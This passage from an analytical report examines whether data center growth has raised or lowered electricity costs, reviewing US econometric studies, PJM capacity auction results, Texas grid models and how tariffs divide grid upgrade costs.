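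This comparison doesn't mean that data centers are taking electricity from Africans. No power line links Virginia to Nigeria, and canceling a data center would not get a power plant built in Nigeria. Building one requires customers who can pay, a utility that banks trust, and lines to carry the power. Companies expect to secure 465 TWh for data centers in five years because they have customers and money. World electricity supply should also grow by about 1,100 TWh a year to 2030 to keep up with demand, so data centers aren't drawing on a fixed amount.

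### Whether data centers delay poorer countries' power plants

Data centers could still hold back supply in poor countries by competing for something both need, most obviously gas turbines. This would happen only if a country wanted a gas plant and could pay for it, but had to wait longer or pay more because other buyers had filled the manufacturers' order books. Even then, data centers would have delayed the plant only if nothing else would have held it up.

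There is reasonable evidence that the queue for turbines has lengthened, but little that it has delayed particular plants in poor countries. The summary of the IEA's 2026 report on AI describes a turbine shortage but doesn't identify which projects have been affected. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a think tank that favors a move away from fossil fuels, warned in October 2025 that turbine shortages would add to the cost and delays of gas plants planned in Vietnam and the Philippines. Both countries import gas or plan to import more, and their plants already had problems with fuel contracts and financing. The warning is credible, but it doesn't show how many months of delay come from turbines, or how much of the turbine shortage comes from data centers.

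The war in the Middle East makes this even harder to work out. It disrupted shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz and pushed gas prices in Asia to their highest level since the 2022–23 energy crisis. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* reports that high prices and supply disruptions are already reducing electricity use in some price-sensitive markets. A government that shelved a gas plant in 2026 may have done so because it couldn't afford the fuel. According to 金融界, the IEA also expects Southeast Asian countries to rely on coal for longer than it previously forecast. 金融界 links the change to demand from cooling and computing, but expensive gas or scarce turbines could also prolong the use of coal.

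Many poor countries can also get around a turbine shortage by building solar farms, which need no gas turbines. The IEA expects renewable generation to grow by about 1,000 TWh a year worldwide, with solar providing more than 600 TWh of that. Solar farms do need transformers and a grid connection, as well as batteries or another plant to supply power after dark. Countries that had planned to use gas for power after dark, or for large factories that run all night, would suffer most from a long wait for turbines.

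Better evidence would come from turbine manufacturers' order books and from utilities. If a utility in Bangladesh had its financing and fuel contract ready in 2025, and the manufacturer delayed delivery from 2028 to 2031 after a rush of American orders, that would be a clear case of harm. Turbine prices would also be useful evidence, since a utility that pays much more for a turbine has less to spend on power lines, even if the turbine arrives on time. Without such records, competition for turbines remains a plausible way for the AI boom to harm some gas-dependent countries, but the size of that harm is unknown.

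## Statistical studies of data centers and past household bills

Households can gain from a data center's power supply without using any of the power, if the data center pays part of the grid costs they would otherwise cover. To find out whether this has happened, researchers have compared past electricity prices in places with many data centers and places with few. Nearly all of this work is American.

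### How a new customer can lower everyone's price

Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year at an average cost of 10 cents per kWh, so it must collect $1 billion. A data center then buys another 1 TWh. If supplying it costs 7 cents per kWh, the total rises to $1.07 billion, but the average over 11 TWh falls to 9.7 cents. If supplying it costs 15 cents, perhaps because the utility needs new lines, the average rises to 10.5 cents. A household that uses 10,000 kWh a year saves $27 in the first case and pays $45 more in the second.

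Extra power can cost less than the average because much of the average pays for plants and wires that already exist. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, give the general condition. If utilities are free to build what they need, a lasting increase in demand lowers the average price when

average price > cost of generating one more kWh + cost of any new capacity it requires

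The last term is zero if existing plants have spare capacity. Watten and colleagues think the condition held almost everywhere in the United States. They estimate that wholesale power in the Northeast cost around 4 cents per kWh from 2014 to 2016, and that new gas capacity costs under 4 cents, even after a recent 60% jump in construction costs. The total is below 8 cents, while the average American customer paid 12 cents. But this total leaves out new power lines, which can be a large part of the cost of connecting a data center.

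Households don't automatically get the saving. If the data center pays only 6 cents for power that costs 7 cents to supply, the utility has to collect $1.01 billion from its original customers, who then pay 10.1 cents, more than before. The average across all customers still falls to 9.7 cents because it includes the data center's 6-cent price.

Higher wholesale prices can also cancel the saving. If the utility in the example buys all its power at the wholesale price, and the data center raises the price of the original 10 TWh by 0.3 cents per kWh, the utility pays another $30 million and the average goes back to 10 cents.

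### Using old highway plans to measure the effect

Watten and colleagues tested whether data centers affected residential electricity prices in 48 states from 2015 to 2024. Companies added 21.3 GW of data center capacity in that decade, not counting cryptocurrency mines.

Simple comparisons show almost no relationship between data center growth and residential electricity prices. When a state's data center capacity grew by 10%, its residential prices were about 0.03% lower. Virginia, where data centers use over 20% of the electricity, had roughly average price increases. But companies choose where to build. If they favor states where they expect power to stay cheap, a simple comparison could miss a price increase caused by data centers. It could miss a decrease if companies favor states whose utilities connect them quickly and those utilities also spend more on their grids.

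To get around this, Watten and colleagues used an instrument, as Dinkelman did with land slope in South Africa. Their instrument is the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan laid out in each state. Telecommunications companies later ran fiber-optic cables along the interstates, and data centers need fast connections, so states with more planned highway tended to attract more data centers. Electricity prices in 2024 can't have influenced the 1947 plan. Watten and colleagues compared states within 16 regions and controlled for population, economic output and household electricity sales.

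A 10% increase in data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by an estimated 0.4% or so, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 1.2%. By that estimate, data centers cut the average household's price by 6% between 2019 and 2024, compared with what it would otherwise have been.

They describe the 6% fall as the result of 160% growth in data center capacity in the average customer's state. But they multiplied their estimate by 1.6, which is a difference in logarithms (strictly, in a similar function that allows for zeros) and corresponds to about a fivefold increase. If capacity had grown by 160%, the same estimate would imply a fall of about 3%. The estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large as the one for the whole decade, although it counts capacity from a later starting year.

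### How far to trust the 6%

Planned highways predict data center capacity poorly. The F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 7.9, below the common cutoff of 10. Watten and colleagues therefore used a test designed for weak instruments and could still reject the hypothesis that data centers had no effect. But the result still depends on the assumption that highways affect electricity prices only through data centers, once population and economic output are taken into account.

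This is only partly convincing. Highways also attracted factories and warehouses, which use electricity and help pay for the grid. Controlling for economic output doesn't fully solve this, because a state full of factories can have the same output as a state full of banks. Highway length also depends on a state's size and terrain, which affect the cost of power lines. It would help to know whether states with more planned highway already had lower prices in the 1990s, before large data centers existed.

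The 1947 highway plan never changes, so the method can't compare a state with itself over time. The estimate could therefore include the effects of anything else that makes prices differ between states in the same region, such as Virginia and the Carolinas. California, Florida, New York and Texas are each their own region, which leaves no states to compare them with, so the highway comparison rests on the other 44 states. Watten and colleagues found an effect of zero when they looked at year-to-year changes. They take this to mean that the benefit builds up slowly, but it would also be consistent with no benefit.

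The size of the estimate is also suspicious. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026) reports that data centers' share of the country's electricity use rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023. That growth added roughly 2.5% to demand. If half the average price covers fixed costs, and the new demand required no new fixed spending, the average price would fall by 1.2%. Households pay about half of the country's total electricity bill, so even if they received the entire saving, their prices would fall by only about 2.5%.

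Cheap new power plants could explain some of the difference, although the estimate barely changed when Watten and colleagues controlled for new wind, solar, gas and battery capacity. The bottom of their confidence interval implies a fall of about 2% between 2019 and 2024, which is easier to believe than 6%.

State comparisons can also miss costs that cross state lines. If data centers in Virginia raise the wholesale price throughout the mid-Atlantic grid, prices rise in New Jersey too, and comparing the two states won't show the increase. Watten and colleagues looked for effects on neighboring states, but the highways of neighboring states were such a poor predictor (F = 0.6) that the test is almost uninformative. They also left out any effect on the national price of natural gas, which they expect was small because generating power for data centers took about 2% of American gas consumption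 in 2024.

The study is reasonable evidence that data centers didn't raise residential prices much in their own states before 2025, but weak evidence that they lowered prices by 6%.

Watten and colleagues warn that the pattern may not continue. New plants may now cost more than old ones because gas turbines and transformers are scarce, tariffs have raised the price of solar panels, and the federal government has delayed approvals for wind and solar projects. If utilities build for data centers that never arrive, the remaining customers must pay for the unused equipment. In a shorter brief on the study, they add that data center construction was fairly modest in those years and that today's much larger AI sites could strain the grid in ways their data don't capture.

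Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that average electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, but that residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. They attribute the 2025 increase to several causes that differ by region, including growing demand, storm damage, fuel costs and work on aging grids. A one-year increase with so many causes doesn't refute the earlier findings, but it falls outside the period that Watten and colleagues studied.

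### When the average price falls but household prices don't

Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, studied total electricity demand rather than data centers alone. In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, they compared inflation-adjusted price changes in 48 states between 2019 and 2024. They controlled for other likely causes, including rooftop solar, renewable energy requirements, dependence on natural gas and California's wildfire costs.

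A state with 10% more growth in electricity use had an average price about 0.6 cents per kWh lower. Wiser and colleagues think fixed costs explain this, because much of the recent spending on wires went to repairing or replacing old equipment, which utilities would have had to do anyway.

That figure covers all customers. For households alone, the relationship was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Businesses accounted for most of the growth, and Wiser and colleagues say the way regulators divide costs has tended to favor large customers. Residential prices also rose faster than commercial and industrial ones.

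The average price across all customers can fall even if nobody pays a lower price. Suppose households in a state use 5 TWh at 14 cents per kWh and businesses use 5 TWh at 8 cents, for an average of 11 cents. A data center then uses 1 TWh at 8 cents. The average falls to 10.7 cents, but every household still pays 14. This change in the mix of customers produces a fall almost half as large as the one Wiser and colleagues found for a 10% increase in demand. Real numbers would differ, but the example is a good reason to give more weight to the residential result.

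Watten and colleagues avoid the problem by studying residential prices separately. Besides the highway estimate, they report that when a state's businesses used 10% more electricity, its residential prices were about 1% lower. They interpret this as a sign that households were not subsidizing businesses on a large scale. But they acknowledge that similar correlations in their utility data may arise because cheap electricity attracts businesses.

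Wiser and colleagues argue that their result may reflect cause and effect, because customers don't change their electricity use much in response to prices within five years. This is a fair point about people already living in a state, but it is less convincing for data centers, whose owners can choose among states before they build, so the result is best treated as a correlation.

### What data centers did to wholesale prices

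*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and the University of California, Davis, studies the part of the bill that extra demand is most likely to raise. It models more than 3,000 American coal, gas and oil generating units. For each hour from 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, the model runs the cheapest available units until they meet demand, and the cost of the last one sets the price. The economists then subtract the electricity that data centers were probably using and run the model again.

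They found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6% on average. By late 2025, the increase was between 0.05 and 0.2 cents per kWh, depending on how heavily data centers used their equipment, which their owners don't disclose. If a household using 10,000 kWh a year paid the full increase, its annual bill would rise by $5 to $20. In the region that includes northern Virginia, the increase was about 0.5 cents per kWh, or more than 10%, which would add $50. In Texas, which has the second-most data centers, it was less than 0.1 cents, probably because developers there built so many new power plants.

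Wholesale energy makes up about half of a typical retail price, so a 2 to 6% rise in wholesale prices means a 1 to 3% rise in retail prices if nothing else changes. Kay and colleagues did not estimate how data centers affected the other half. They call that effect ambiguous, because data centers share the cost of existing wires but also need new ones.

This study and the highway study can therefore both be right. Data centers could add 2% to a household's bill through energy costs and cut 3% from it through the household's share of the cost of wires, leaving the household slightly better off. Kay and colleagues also assumed the same power plants would exist without data centers. With lower demand, owners would have built fewer plants or closed more, so the lasting effect on wholesale prices is probably smaller than the model's estimate.

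In one of the model's middle scenarios, data centers increased total payments for power from these plants by $34.4 billion between 2021 and 2025. Of this, $21.8 billion covered fuel and other running costs. The plants' owners kept the remaining $12.6 billion as extra profit, paid for by everyone who bought power, including the data centers.

The $12.6 billion overstates the lasting transfer. About $7.0 billion comes from regions where utilities own their plants and regulators base prices on costs. Kay and colleagues expect customers there to get this money back eventually. In regions with competitive wholesale markets, plant owners can keep the other $5.6 billion or so. Their shareholders are a much narrower group than the people who pay electricity bills.

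In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) likewise expect planned data centers in Texas to raise household costs mostly through wholesale prices.

### Whether households have subsidized data centers

In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) reviewed 11 studies of data centers and electricity prices and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. E3 acknowledges that there are few studies and that many show only correlations, so the finding partly reflects how little research exists.

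E3 produced two of the more detailed studies. One compared what data centers paid with the cost of supplying them in four utility territories, in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi. On average, each data center paid its utility $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. Spread over a million households, that would be $3.40 each. Amazon paid for the study, and four territories can't represent the whole country.

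E3 did the other study for the Virginia legislature's research commission. It found that data centers had been paying their share under the state's existing rules, but warned that fast growth could shift costs to other customers until regulators next updated prices. It also said that large growth was unlikely to lower prices in the near term without heavy investment in power plants and lines.

Even if a data center pays the full cost of its own wires and power, its demand may make everyone else's power more expensive. Households can therefore be worse off without subsidizing data centers. E3's answer on subsidies does not address this effect on wholesale prices.

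Beer and colleagues also describe a study that did find higher prices, *The Local Economic Effects of Data Center Entry* (2026) by Yue and Zeng of Georgia Tech. It compared counties before and after their first data center opened with counties that had none. Where few neighboring counties shared the same utility, residential prices rose by 3.6% and industrial prices by 6.6%. Elsewhere, the effects were weaker or not statistically significant. Yue and Zeng suspect that their method understates these effects, because a utility that raises prices across many counties also raises them in the comparison counties.

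The study compares the same places before and after, which is an advantage over the highway method. But developers may choose counties that were about to grow anyway, and growth can raise prices by itself. The typical data center in the study was also small, at 10 MW, and the clearest results come from small utilities, which have fewer customers to share the cost of a new line. A whole state's average could change little, or even fall, despite a 3.6% increase in those counties.

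*Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025) often comes up in the same debate, although it doesn't examine past bills. It simulates the power systems of Texas, the mid-Atlantic and the western United States, and finds that total costs are lower when data centers move some of their work away from hours of peak demand than when they don't. This is a good argument for flexibility, but it can't show whether customers would have paid less with no data centers at all.

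### Who paid for the research

| Study | Kind of evidence | Funding or affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | Causal estimate, if the highway instrument is valid | No funder named; two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities |
| Wiser and colleagues | Correlation across states | US Department of Energy |
| Kay and colleagues | Simulation of past wholesale prices | Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper |
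| Knittel and colleagues | Simulation of flexible data centers | Working paper from an MIT center that cooperates with industry |
| Beer and colleagues | Review of other studies | Data Center Coalition, an industry group, which reviewed the text before publication |
| Rivera Rivota and colleagues | Review of other studies | Google.org, Google's charitable arm |

Utilities profit from building equipment for new customers, and technology companies want permission to build data centers, so both benefit from research that finds no harm to households. That is a reason to check these studies closely, but not to dismiss them. Wiser and colleagues, who had public funding, also found that average prices tended to fall as demand grew. Beer and colleagues, paid by the data center industry, give a fair account of the Georgia Tech study, but readers could easily mistake their claim that there is no evidence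 of a subsidy for a claim that data centers haven't raised anyone's bill.

### Why averages don't show how poorer households fared

Watten, Wiser, Kay and their colleagues all report average prices without breaking the results down by household income. The same price change can affect a poorer household more. Suppose a family with an income of $20,000 spends $1,500 a year on electricity, and one with $150,000 spends $2,500. A 4% price increase costs the poorer family $60, or 0.3% of its income, and the richer one $100, or 0.07%. A 4% cut would matter more to the poorer family, even though it would save the richer one more money.

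How a price change affects a household also depends on how the utility structures it. Most bills combine a fixed monthly charge with a charge for each kilowatt-hour. If a utility cuts the price of electricity by 0.5 cents per kWh but raises the fixed charge by $30 a year, a household that uses 8,000 kWh a year saves $10, one that uses 12,000 kWh saves $30, and one that uses 4,000 kWh pays $10 more. Poorer households tend to use less electricity, though some live in badly insulated homes and use a lot. Watten and colleagues had no data on individual households' consumption or price plans, so they couldn't detect these differences.

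In an appendix on where companies build, Kay and colleagues report that counties with data centers have a median household income of $81,069, compared with $64,439 in other counties, and a lower poverty rate. Richer households don't necessarily bear the cost, because utilities often charge the same prices across many counties. A poor household may therefore help pay for a data center in a wealthy suburb, or share in the savings, while the suburb collects the property tax.

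Rivera Rivota and colleagues note that utilities know far more about their costs than regulators or consumer groups do, and that researchers have found this especially hurts lower-income households. California and New York are trying to correct for this gap when they set prices. These findings concern electricity pricing in general and don't show how much data centers have cost or saved poorer customers. Utilities could help answer that by releasing anonymous billing records from before and after a data center arrived, marked to show which households received low-income discounts.

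## Capacity auctions and grid models when supply is scarce

The studies of past electricity bills mostly cover years when American grids had spare power plants. When plants are scarce, a new customer can raise the price for everyone who buys through the same market, including people who use no more electricity than before.

### How a small shortage becomes a large transfer

In a capacity auction, the grid operator forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and accepts offers from power plants, cheapest first, until it has enough. Every accepted plant receives the same price, which in a simple auction is the highest offer accepted.

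Suppose a region needs 100 GW. Plant owners offer 102 GW of capacity at $30 per megawatt per day, and more at $300. The price is $30, and customers pay 100,000 × 30 × 365 = $1.1 billion a year. Data centers then add 3 GW of demand. The operator has to accept 1 GW at $300, so the price of all 103 GW rises to $300, and the original customers pay $10.95 billion a year.

Going by what the plants asked for, the extra 3 GW costs only about $130 million a year. The data centers pay about $330 million, so in the usual sense nobody is subsidizing them. Everyone else still pays $9.9 billion more:

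transfer = increase in price × capacity that existing customers need

Nearly all of this goes to owners who were willing to make their plants available for $30. The payment uses few real resources, but it moves money from everyone who pays an electricity bill to a smaller group of shareholders and other owners.

### PJM's auctions

Something close to this has happened in PJM, which operates the grid for 13 states and Washington, D.C. The prices and totals below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last two columns come from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

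| Year of delivery (from June) | Price per MW-day | Total | Data center load in the forecast | Amount attributed to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 7.9 GW | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 12.0 GW | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 17.1 GW | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 21.5 GW | $6.3 billion |

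For 2026/27, 134,205 MW × $329.17 per MW-day × 365 days gives the $16.1 billion. The same calculation for 2024/25 gives $1.6 billion, which is below the actual total because some parts of the region paid more than the main price that year. A household that adds 2 kW to the peak would pay $21 a year for capacity at the 2024/25 price and $240 at the 2026/27 price, if its supplier passed on the full price.

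Not every customer pays that price. PJM points out that utilities with their own plants or long-term contracts are protected from it. The totals also aren't fully comparable from year to year, because Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, arranged its own capacity outside the auction until 2025/26. Some of the $12.5 billion increase that year came from Dominion joining the auction.

Very little of the money pays for new plants. In the 2028/29 auction, new and expanded plants provided 525 of the 138,318 MW. At $325 per MW-day, they will receive about $62 million, or 0.4% of the total. Most of the rest goes to existing plants, and some goes to customers who promise to cut their use in an emergency. The payments to existing plants aren't all windfall profit, since some old plants might have closed if the price had stayed near $30 per MW-day.

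### How much of the increase came from data centers

PJM changed several rules just before the price jumped. PJM (2024) lists a new method of crediting plants for how much they contribute to reliability, and new modelling of extreme weather, alongside a 3,243 MW increase in forecast peak demand. Beer and colleagues estimate that demand growth, mostly from data centers, caused about half of the price increase in 2025/26. Rule changes, plant closures and other causes account for the other half. Their estimate implies that demand growth accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $12.5 billion.

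Monitoring Analytics attributes $9.3 billion to data centers in the same auction. It removed existing and expected data centers from the demand forecast, recalculated the auction total, and subtracted that from the actual total. Its *Complaint of the Independent Market Monitor for PJM* (2025) gives $7.3 billion for 2026/27, an increase of 82% over the total without data centers.

The two estimates for 2025/26 differ partly because the causes interact. Suppose a grid has 6 GW to spare, new rules remove 5 GW of credited capacity, and data centers add 5 GW of demand. Either change alone would leave enough supply, but together they leave the grid 4 GW short and raise the price. Removing the data centers would eliminate the whole price increase, and so would reversing the rules. The monitor's method would attribute all of the increase to data centers, while a method that divides it among the causes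 might attribute half. The monitor's method reasonably estimates what customers would have paid without data centers, but it doesn't show that the rule changes had no effect.

It also provides little information about the long run. With lower prices, owners would probably have closed more plants, which would have tightened supply anyway. The monitor partly agrees. RTO Insider, a trade publication, quotes it as saying that PJM might eventually have run short without data centers, but slowly enough to give the market more time to respond.

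The amount attributed to data centers has fallen since 2025/26, even though their forecast load has nearly tripled. Price limits explain much of this. Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro filed a complaint about the maximum price in December 2024, and PJM agreed to a temporary cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175. The cap holds down the actual price, and the floor limits how far the price can fall when the monitor recalculates it without data centers. When the monitor ignores the limits, it attributes $14.2 billion to data centers for 2026/27, almost twice as much as with them.

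PJM has used similar limits in all three auctions since. It estimates that without them, the 2028/29 price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago, for a total cost of $29.7 billion. If plant owners would have made the same offers without the cap, it saved customers about $13.3 billion.

Data centers have already raised the cost of wholesale power. According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), wholesale power cost $114.50 per MWh in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Without data centers' effect on capacity prices, it would have cost $103.40. That $11.10 difference is 1.1 cents per kWh, or $111 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kWh and pays all of it. Most of the increase since 2025 came from the price of energy, which averaged $155 per MWh in January 2026. Data centers probably raised energy prices too, but the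 1.1 cents includes only their effect on capacity prices.

### Paying the maximum and still running short

PJM's July 2026 auction left the region 6,831 MW short of its reliability target for 2028/29, even at the capped price. PJM expects to have about 15% more capacity than peak demand, instead of the 20% it wants. The shortfall doesn't mean there will be blackouts, but customers will pay about eleven times the 2024/25 capacity price for a grid with smaller reserves.

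PJM planned to fill the gap with an emergency purchase of capacity. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM delayed the purchase in September because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale power, approved only part of the plan and had concerns about who would pay. PJM now hopes to start on March 1, 2027. *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) says that the large loads responsible for the shortage are meant to bear the cost.

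The purchase may be much smaller than PJM first expected. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may need as little as 630 MW. If so, most of the shortage in July came from expected demand that utilities no longer forecast for that year. A shortage of 630 MW might still have pushed the price to the cap, so the revision doesn't prove that customers overpaid. But they are paying for forecast data centers as well as existing ones. Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centers in the 2027/28 auction was for ones not yet built.

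High prices are supposed to end a shortage by attracting new plants. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, explains why this hasn't happened. Developers struggle to get permits and equipment. The auction guarantees a price for only one year, while a new plant needs many years of income, and nobody knows how many data centers will arrive or what rules future auctions will have. New Jersey is especially exposed to high auction prices because its suppliers buy capacity through PJM's markets. Average electricity bills there rose by 17 to 20% in 2025, partly because of the auctions.

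### A model of when investors build

Investors may also hold back because new plants lower the price they get for power from their existing plants. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models this effect mathematically, using figures for Texas. Ordinary demand starts at 55 GW and grows by 3% a year. Data center demand starts at 8 GW and grows by an average of 6 GW a year, with additions at random times. The price adjusts until demand equals supply. It starts at $30 per MWh and would reach $60 in ten years if nobody built new plants.

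They then added plants at rates based mostly on construction from 2015 to 2025, about 5.8 GW a year in total, and ran 1,000 simulations. The average price in 2031 was $33.43, with a standard deviation of $5.87. The price fell below $30 in some runs.

This mild average increase depends on two generous assumptions. The model counts solar and wind farms at full capacity, although a solar farm produces nothing at night. It also assumes that ordinary customers respond strongly to prices. In the model's equation, the fraction of their normal demand that remains at price P is

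1.75 × (1 − P / 70)

At $50 per MWh, households in the model would keep half of their demand and data centers would keep 69%. Real households don't halve their electricity use when the wholesale price rises by two cents per kWh, so prices would have to rise further to balance supply and demand. If households did cut back that much, they would also lose the use of that electricity, a loss that the price alone doesn't measure.

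Crosier and colleagues next let a single owner of all the power plants decide how fast to build. Suppose the owner has 60 GW of plants and earns $35 per MWh. Another 100 MW would bring in about $3,500 an hour. If the added supply lowers the market price by 7 cents per MWh, the owner loses $4,200 an hour on its existing 60 GW and is better off not building. In their simulations, investment slows or stops while data centers are still arriving.

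A newcomer with no other plants would gain the $3,500 and lose nothing, so this argument is much weaker in a market that new companies can easily enter. The argument is stronger if a few large owners control the good sites, grid connections and turbine orders. The model shows that a shortage can be profitable for existing owners, but not that they are causing the shortage in PJM.

### A model of Texas in 2030

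Zhou and colleagues estimated what planned data centers would do to household costs in Texas, which has no capacity market. They placed 371 announced projects, including some already running, on a simplified map of the grid. The projects would total 38.9 GW by 2030. They assumed the data centers would run at about 90% of full power and simulated May to October using weather from five past years.

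Without new equipment, unmet demand would equal 9.5 to 13.4% of the electricity supplied. Zhou and colleagues therefore searched for the cheapest combination of new plants, batteries and power lines. Building only plants and batteries would cost an average of $16.7 billion a year. Allowing new lines as well would reduce that to $4.5 billion, because lines can bring power from places where plants are easier to build.

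Crosier and colleagues used the cheaper combination to calculate wholesale prices. With 2023 weather, the average price rose from $26.43 to $37.67 per MWh, which adds 1.12 cents per kWh to household costs. At the study's assumed average of 55 GW for Texas's other customers, the same increase all year would cost them about $5.4 billion.

In a separate, more detailed model, strengthening the grid to survive the failure of any one line would cost $32.4 billion, or $2.7 billion a year over 40 years at 8% interest. Zhou and colleagues divided this cost among customers by their electricity use at the summer peaks. Data centers would pay about 30%, and a typical household would pay 0.52 cents per kWh.

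Household electricity prices rise by a total of 1.64 cents per kWh in summer, with 68% of the increase coming from wholesale prices. A household using 10,000 kWh a year would pay $164 more if the summer increase applied all year. If companies can build gas plants beside the data centers, the increase falls to 0.92 cents, mainly because wholesale prices rise less. These plants would still be connected to the grid, so the result doesn't apply to data centers that run entirely on their own power.

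| Change to the main case | Increase for households (cents per kWh) |
|---|---|
| Different weather years | 1.28 to 2.26 |
| Gas plants allowed beside data centers | 0.92 |
| Data centers pay none of the new grid costs | 1.87 |
| Gas price halved | 1.11 |
| Gas price 50% higher | 1.56 |
| Different assumed costs of a blackout | 1.42 to 2.08 |

Oddly, the increase is smaller both when gas is cheaper and when it is more expensive, probably because of how the model handles extreme prices. New plants earn much of their income in a few hours of severe scarcity, and Zhou and colleagues leave out anything above Texas's price cap of $5,000 per MWh, an amount that varies between runs. Without the cap, the wholesale increase stays between 2.4 and 2.7 cents in the 2023 runs they compare. When they modeled Texas's actual scarcity pricing rules, the increase was 0.81 cents with 2023 weather but 2.34 to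 2.89 cents with weather from the other four years.

An obvious weakness of the estimate is that it treats every announced data center as finished, though companies often announce projects they never build. With only a quarter of the announced load, the wholesale increase falls less than proportionally, from 1.12 cents to 0.67. The treatment of extreme prices may affect both figures, so 0.67 is no more certain than the main estimate.

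The grid costs are less certain still. The model used to calculate prices includes only $0.14 billion a year of new lines, about a twentieth of the amount in the detailed grid model, and Zhou and colleagues didn't recalculate prices using the detailed model's stronger grid. They also left out winter, when Texas had its worst recent blackout. They describe the results as modelled effects under stated assumptions, not forecasts of real bills. The direction of the wholesale effect is more believable than the exact figure of 1.64 cents.

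### Whether on-site gas plants raise fuel prices

A data center with its own gas plant can stay out of the capacity market, but it still buys gas. Critics argue that this raises gas prices for other power plants and for homes heated with gas. As in a capacity auction, a higher price would apply to all buyers.

There is little direct evidence on how large this effect is. The US Energy Information Administration's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) supports only the first step in the argument, that data centers will increase the burning of fossil fuels. Zhou and colleagues treat the price of fuel as fixed, so their estimate of 0.92 cents leaves out any increase in fuel prices that the new gas plants might cause.

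The on-site gas plants that the IEA thinks may power data centers by 2030 could generate 77 to 182 TWh a year. At 40% efficiency, they would burn 193 to 455 TWh of gas, or 2 to 5% of the roughly 10,000 TWh that the United States burns each year. If gas prices rise by 1 to 2% for each 1% of extra demand, this would raise them by 2 to 9%, adding roughly 0.05 to 0.2 cents per kWh for a power plant that spends $25 on fuel per MWh. The price response is an assumption, and the effect could be larger where pipelines are already full.

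Even this probably overstates the effect of putting plants on site, because if the data centers used the grid, gas plants would supply much of their power. Producing 1 TWh takes 2.5 TWh of gas in an on-site plant that is 40% efficient and 1.8 TWh in a grid plant that is 55% efficient, so generating on site adds only 0.7 TWh of gas use. It adds the full 2.5 TWh if the grid would have used new wind or solar farms instead. On-site gas therefore seems likely to raise fuel prices a little, and in PJM that could cost households less than adding the same demand to a capacity market that is already short of supply.

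### Why past and forecast effects differ

Watten and colleagues found that data centers lowered residential prices between 2015 and 2024, while PJM's auctions and the Texas model point to higher costs. Timing explains much of the difference, because PJM's first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025, after the study period.

Their explanation for lower prices also requires utilities to be free to build what they need, and a large enough rise in wholesale prices can cancel the saving from shared fixed costs. Kay and colleagues put that rise at no more than 0.2 cents per kWh nationally by late 2025, so households could have gained or lost slightly. In PJM, the effect of capacity prices alone was 1.1 cents per kWh in early 2026, and data centers would need to cover an implausibly large share of fixed costs to offset that.

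How much a shortage raises prices also depends on market design. In PJM's auction, a shortage automatically raises the price of power from every existing plant, which isn't the case where a utility owns its plants and regulators set prices from its costs. Beer and colleagues report that Texas and Virginia had the largest growth in demand and the smallest price increases, and that a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study found a similar pattern except in the PJM region. Virginia is in PJM, but Dominion's plants protect many of its customers, so location alone doesn't determine who pays.

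The studies also measure different things. Watten and colleagues use the full residential price, which includes any savings from sharing the cost of existing wires. Monitoring Analytics measures the capacity market, and its totals include businesses and customers with their own supply. Zhou and colleagues count the cost of new lines but not the savings when data centers help pay for existing ones. If the existing lines cost $5 billion a year and data centers paid 30% of that, other customers would save about 0.3 cents per kWh, reducing the 1.64-cent increase to about 1.3 cents.

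Prices could fall again once construction catches up with demand. Crosier and colleagues report waits of five to seven years for new gas turbines, so prices may not fall before the early 2030s. PJM has also already set its main capacity prices through May 2029.

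## Tariffs, contracts and pledges that decide who pays

Regulators have little control over the price in a capacity auction once power plants are scarce, but they have much more control over who pays for the lines, substations and plants that utilities build for data centers. Depending on their rules, households pay either half the cost of a line that serves a single company or none of it.

### Dividing the cost of one grid upgrade

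Suppose a utility builds a line and a substation to connect a data center and has to collect $20 million a year to pay for them. It could split the cost among customer groups by their demand in the grid's busiest hour, split it by the energy they use over the year, or charge it all to the data center.

| | Households | Other businesses | Data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand in the busiest hour | 1,000 MW | 600 MW | 400 MW |
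| Energy used in a year | 4 TWh | 3 TWh | 3 TWh |
| Payment if divided by peak demand | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million |
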